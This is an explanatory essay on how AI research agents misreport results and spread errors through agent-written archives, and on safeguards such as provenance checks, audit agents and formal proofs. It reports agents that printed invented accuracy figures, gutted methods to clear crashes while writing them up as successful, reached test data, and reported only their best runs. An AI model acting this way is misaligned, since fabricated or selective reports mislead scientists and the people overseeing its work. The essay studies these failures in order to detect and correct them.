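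Someone who read only the papers would have missed most of this. An automatic reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as human submissions to a leading AI conference (5.42). Other AI reviewers that could also open the code and logs gave Claude Code's papers an average score 0.85 points lower, though some of that drop may be because they marked more strictly.

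Alfaqeeh and colleagues investigated where the wrong numbers come from. They used the files from *Into the Unknown*, a 2026 benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-up papers to 15 recent studies in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. An AI judge passed only 21 of the 135 papers on research integrity. A paper failed if it missed any one criterion, so some of the faults were small. One paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320.

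The researchers labelled 256 numbers from a sample of 18 papers by hand. They set aside 45 that were not results, traced 158 to the right entry in the agent's files and found no proper support for the other 53. Only six of those 53 appeared nowhere in the files. The other 47 were real numbers taken from the wrong place. For example, an agent might report a standard deviation as an average, or credit its new method with the score of the older method it was supposed to beat.

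The sample deliberately included many numbers that a program had already traced. After adjusting for this, an estimated quarter to a third of the numbers in these papers lacked proper support, and about four fifths of those were misplaced. Most of the errors were therefore not invented results. Even the six missing numbers may have been calculated during the writing and never saved. However, a misplaced number distorts a meta-analysis as much as an invented one.

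OpenAI's astra-6 passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents passed on none. The judge also ran on an OpenAI model and might have favoured OpenAI's agents, but a second judge running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ranked them first too. In a sample of 30 papers, the second judge passed 12 and the first passed 6. There is good evidence that agents misreport their results, but the measured failure rate depends heavily on the agent and the judge.

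### How errors pass through a team of agents

Many systems divide the work among several agents, so one agent's mistake can become another's starting point. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced faulty statements through three "deep research" systems, which search the web and write long reports with citations. In one of them, Nvidia's AI-Q, information passes through three main agents after a planner has drawn up an outline:

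1. A searcher summarises the web pages that a query returns. Of the sampled sentences in its summaries, 62.0% contained a mistake.
2. A researcher turns the summaries into notes with citations. Here the rate was 70.8%.
3. An orchestrator, the agent that directs the others, combines the notes into the final report. Its rate was 30.9%.

Suppose a web page reports that a drug halved the number of broken hips in one small trial. The searcher summarises the page correctly. The researcher copies the finding into its notes but drops the citation. The orchestrator then writes that the drug halves broken hips "in stroke patients", though none of its sources mentioned stroke. The tracing method compares each agent's output only with what that agent received, so it would attribute the missing citation to the researcher and the invented detail to the orchestrator.

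The method traced 84.7% of the faults in AI-Q's final reports to the orchestrator and about 15% to earlier agents. The earlier agents made more mistakes but caused fewer of the final faults, partly because much of what they wrote never reached the report. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were statements its inputs did not support, and the rest were citation faults. The method counts using a statement that arrived without a citation as an error, so some faults attributed to the orchestrator may have started with a citation lost earlier.

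This is direct evidence that errors pass between agents, but it is limited. The study used only 20 research questions, and human annotators agreed with the automated verdict on 76% of 50 sentences. The systems summarised web pages and did not run experiments. The team also tested two simple changes, telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information and giving it excerpts from the sources in place of the researcher's notes. Together, these led to a 5% increase in the share of claims that their citations supported.

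Lost citations also make later correction harder. If a journal retracts the source, nobody can tell from the report that it relied on it. Similarly, a list of papers citing Sato's trials would miss the Japanese guideline on vitamin K.

### Archives that agents write and read

Schmidgall and Moor (2025) built AgentRxiv, a preprint server where agents publish papers for other agents. As soon as one agent uploads a paper, all of them can access it. When an agent searches the server, a program returns the papers closest in meaning to the query, regardless of whether their results are sound.

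In the main experiment, agents wrote 40 papers on how to improve a small language model's score on 500 mathematics problems by changing its instructions. Before writing each paper, the agents read five earlier ones from the archive. The best score rose from 70.2% to 78.2%, and three further runs averaged 77.4%. When agents had no access to the archive, the best score levelled off at 73.8%. The agents with access clearly built on earlier papers, and they openly presented some of their techniques as second versions of older ones.

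Some of the papers also contained false results. Schmidgall and Moor call hallucination arguably the most prevalent challenge they faced. When an agent's code crashed, a repair program sometimes deleted the core of the method to clear the error. Sometimes the system wrote code that printed realistic accuracy figures without running an experiment. Other times, agents planned a method that needed a setting the chosen model didn't allow, removed the setting to stop the error, and then wrote the paper as though the method had worked. Schmidgall and Moor suspect that scoring the drafts encouraged this, because drafts with better results probably got higher marks.

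People checked the code and output behind the accuracy figures that Schmidgall and Moor reported, so the overall gains are credible. The agents, however, could read a new paper before anyone had checked it. If a share f of the papers is false and the search doesn't favour either kind, an agent that reads five papers will meet at least one false one with probability

1 − (1 − f)⁵

The chance that at least one of five independent papers is false is 23% if one paper in 20 is false, and 84% at the 31% mismatch rate that Zhang and colleagues found for Claude Code.

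An agent that reads a false paper doesn't necessarily rely on it. If it tries to improve the paper's technique, it has to test the new version, and the false gain may not appear in that test. But the second agent may misreport its own test, or use the false result as background without testing it. The experiment measured the best score the agents reached, which doesn't show how often either happened.

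A later system, Station, has a similar archive. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, ran six agents in it at a time, using models from three companies. Each new agent works alone for its first 20 rounds before it can read the archive, which gives it a chance to develop its own ideas. An agent can also inherit an earlier agent's private notes, so a mistake could outlast the agent that made it.

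Du and Chung gave the agents the research questions from three published papers, withheld the findings and cut off web access. The agents recovered 62.7% of the findings on average, compared with 15.4% for a system in which one agent directed the others. This is good evidence that agents sharing an archive can reach true results. The test didn't measure how many papers in the archive were false, and the comparison doesn't isolate the archive's contribution.

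*aiXiv* (2025) describes another archive and a plan to let agents learn from its papers, reviews and revisions through reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards good outcomes. A false paper could then affect the models' weights, where nobody can attach a retraction notice to it.

### From false papers to a distorted literature

One AI system might then publish a claim, a second might cite it as earlier evidence, and the claim might reappear as a confirmed finding, although nobody has run an independent experiment. Chauhan calls this "replication laundering". Readers would count the same evidence more than once, as in the earlier example of three papers based on one invented data set. Chauhan acknowledges that the argument is structural and lacks direct evidence.

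Chauhan also tries to estimate how strongly AI systems could exaggerate the bias already in the literature. The starting point is the "null result gap":

gap = share of published hypotheses presented as successful − share that hold up

For psychology, Chauhan assumes that the literature presents 92% of hypotheses as successful and takes 36% as the share that hold up, from a project that repeated 100 studies. The gap is 0.56. The "amplification index" then multiplies three numbers, one each for the bias added when a system searches for papers, writes about them and evaluates the result:

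1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 = 2.18

Elsewhere in the same paper, the index also includes the gap:

0.56 × 1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 = 1.22

These are two different quantities with the same name, and neither is a measurement. Chauhan chose the three multipliers after reading research on related biases and did not measure them in any AI research system. The definition requires each multiplier to be at least 1, so the index cannot represent a system that reduces bias, such as one that searches for failed replications.

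The multiplier for searching also counts publication bias twice. Chauhan justifies it partly with a study in which strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null results, but that bias has already helped to create the gap. The 2.18 also cannot mean that the gap doubles. If 36% of the hypotheses hold up, the gap is at most 0.64 even if the literature presents every one as successful, and that is only 14% larger than 0.56. Chauhan is right that biases in the same direction can add up, but the index doesn't measure how much.

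#### Studies with correlated errors

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, examine the related danger that studies by AI systems may share the same errors. In their simulation, AI lets scientists run more studies, which averages out random errors, but it also makes the remaining errors more alike and leaves out null results. Under these assumptions, knowledge grows fastest at an intermediate level of AI use. They present the simulation as an illustration, not as evidence.

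The underlying arithmetic is simple. If n equally precise studies have errors with a correlation of r between each pair, their average is only as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent studies. With a correlation of 0.2, ten studies are worth about 3.6 independent ones, 100 are worth 4.8, and even a million are worth no more than 5. An ordinary meta-analysis would treat the 100 studies as independent and report a confidence interval less than a quarter as wide as it should be.

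Nobody knows the true correlation for studies by research agents, but Bao and colleagues provide some evidence on how similar the models' ideas are. They asked 26 language models for hypotheses based on questions from recent preprints. Hypotheses from models without a separate reasoning step were similar, while those from reasoning models were about as varied as the human authors' own. Similar ideas don't necessarily lead to similar errors, and studies of varied ideas could still share a fault in their code or data.

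The same study found that every model proposed the absence of an expected effect less often than human authors did. Across nearly 39 million papers in medicine and social science, the share of abstracts with a null statement had been rising but fell after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. This is consistent with AI making the literature more one-sided, but many other things changed in those years, and the analysis didn't identify which authors had used AI. It also didn't examine fabricated results, so it doesn't establish the last step in the chain.

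### How agents differ from human fraudsters

Yoshitaka Fujii produced his 172 retracted papers over a long career. An AgentRxiv paper took 1.36 hours on average and cost $3.11, so at that rate one group of agents could write 172 papers in about ten days for $535. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) argues that the work of producing a plausible paper used to filter out some bad research. AI has reduced the work of writing a paper much more than the work of checking one.

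A human fraudster's influence also depends on how much one person can produce, and few have dominated the evidence on a question as Fujii did. If laboratories everywhere use the same model, a fault in it could affect most of the studies on a question, even if they have different authors. Reviewers could test for this by grouping studies by the model that ran them and leaving out one group at a time, but only if authors name the model.

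Fear of exposure deters some scientists from fraud, but an agent has no career to lose. The people who run agents and publish their papers do have careers at stake, so journals and universities can hold them responsible. Agents may not intend to deceive, but a system that selects drafts with impressive results will still tend to keep errors that exaggerate success.

Fabrication by research agents is in some ways easier to investigate than fabrication by people. Many of the records behind Stapel's and Boldt's work were missing, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues could download the working files for all 135 papers in the benchmark. Repeating an agent's work can also be cheap. The 117 papers in Zhang's test cost about $1,000 in total to produce.

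These advantages disappear if nobody keeps or publishes the records. A survey cited by Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that developers of AI research systems seldom release the intermediate outputs needed to check a result. Repetition is also easy only for work done on a computer. Repeating a drug trial designed by an agent still requires recruiting patients.

### Why machine-checked proofs are safer to reuse

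Mathematics has the strongest protection against false results. A mathematician or an agent can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program then checks that every step follows from the axioms and theorems already proved. An agent that wants to use another agent's theorem can rerun the check, usually in far less time than it took to find the proof, instead of trusting a written summary.

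The formal files also record exactly which proofs depend on which lemmas. If someone removes a faulty lemma, every later proof that used it fails the check until someone repairs that proof, so the correction reaches them all without anyone tracing citations or emailing authors.

People still have to check that the formal statement matches the theorem in the accompanying paper, because a program can correctly verify a proof of the wrong theorem. They also have to check that nobody has added an unjustified axiom. These checks take much less work than rereading a long proof.

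Ma wants to extend part of this approach to other sciences with "blueprints", which divide a study into claims, evidence and assumptions and record how they are connected. But Ma accepts that research outside mathematics has nothing equivalent to formal proof. A blueprint can direct a reviewer to the measurement behind a claim, but no program can prove that someone took the measurement correctly. Rerunning an agent's code can likewise reproduce a number without showing that the experiment was good.

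### How well the safeguards work

#### Provenance records

Provenance is the record of which data, code and sources a result came from. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that uses an agent's files to check the provenance of the numbers in the agent's paper. For each number, it searches the files for entries with the same value and compares their labels with the words around the number in the paper. It then repeats this with ten slightly different values. It certifies the number only if the labels match well enough and none of the ten other values produces as good a match.

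The program certified the value 0.8749 in one paper because it matched an entry labelled as the entropy described in the paper's sentence. It did not certify the value 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in another agent's files, because the best match was a configuration setting.

Human labellers confirmed 78 (92%) of the 85 numbers the program certified in the labelled sample. The program's main weakness is that it could certify only about 23% of the results. The labellers traced most of the rest, so a missing certificate is a reason to look further, not evidence of misconduct. An AI model given the same evidence accepted nearly all the sound numbers, but also 19 of the 47 misplaced ones. Among claims not used for tuning, 52 numbers passed both methods, and 51 of them were sound.

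A provenance check also depends on the files containing real results. If an agent's code prints an invented accuracy figure, as happened with AgentRxiv, the program can trace the number to a log and certify it. This kind of fabrication may have become less common, because the judge in *Into the Unknown* found hard-coded values in only 1% of its checks for them. A provenance check would also miss selective reporting. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe another test in which agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each data set, with little or no mention of the others.

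A fuller record of a study can help other agents understand it. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format for agents that keeps parts of the research process a normal paper leaves out. The format raised the accuracy of agents' answers about the research from 72.4% to 93.7%, but raised the rate of successful reproduction only from 57.4% to 64.4%.

#### Audit agents and checks between agents

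*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records every action. Separate audit agents can search the record, repeat an analysis or return the project to an earlier state. In a test with planted errors, an audit agent achieved an F1 score of 96.5%. This score combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that were correct. The share of problems reported by people that matched planted errors was nine times as high among those who could use an audit agent as among those who had only the paper and code.

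Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, so a real case is more persuasive. The audit agents found that a research agent had gained access to the test data while building a model, which could have made the model look better than it was. The team found the round where this happened, restored an earlier version, blocked access to the test data and reran the affected work. They could do this because the system had recorded what came before and after the error.

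*Scientist Crew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) describes a system that writes papers with 30 agents and checks each piece of work before the next agent uses it. The system recalculates numbers from the raw results and compares citations with the abstracts of the cited papers. It stopped 85 problems in real runs, but these ranged from missing references to tables too wide for the page, so the total is a poor measure of how many false findings it prevented. In a separate test, it flagged every citation that the team had deliberately pointed at the wrong paper.

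People who audited the finished papers found few wrong numbers but several conclusions that went beyond the experiments. For example, the system had approved a statement about a whole class of methods when the study had tested only one. Nguyen and Bagci then made the system list what each study had not tested. On the same papers, it caught four of the five overbroad sentences, up from three. The sample is very small, and they developed the fix after seeing those errors.

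An accurate citation of a fabricated paper would pass the citation check, which tests only whether the source supports the sentence.

#### Scoring systems on retracted work

Chauhan proposes a score that penalises AI systems for relying on retracted papers:

score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all citations that support a claim)

If there are no supporting citations, the denominator is set to 1, so an answer that cites nothing gets a perfect score. Chauhan estimates that a system that cites widely and never checks for retractions would still score about 0.998, because retracted papers are rare. The score could distinguish good systems from bad ones only on subjects with many retracted papers, such as Fujii's anti-nausea trials. Chauhan recommends using it on those subjects but doesn't report testing it.

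The score covers agent-written research less well because it depends on journal retractions, and a false paper in an agents' archive may never be retracted. Chauhan's example disclosure form for AI research systems includes a more direct protection, which is to keep generated reports out of the search collection until a person has audited them. This would slow the agents down and require human labor.

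#### Retractions that travel automatically

Agents could make it much easier to correct papers that depend on a false result. If every agent had to record which earlier results its conclusions relied on, a program could use those records to find all the papers that depended on a withdrawn one, mark them as awaiting review and rerun their analyses without the false result. Queen and colleagues did something similar within one project when they restored the earlier version and repeated the affected work.

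Doing this across many archives would require shared identifiers for results, not just for papers, and operators willing to pay for the reruns. The records would also have to distinguish papers that depend on a result from those that only mention it. If a model had learned a false result during training, no record would link its later papers to that result, so they could repeat it without appearing on the list.
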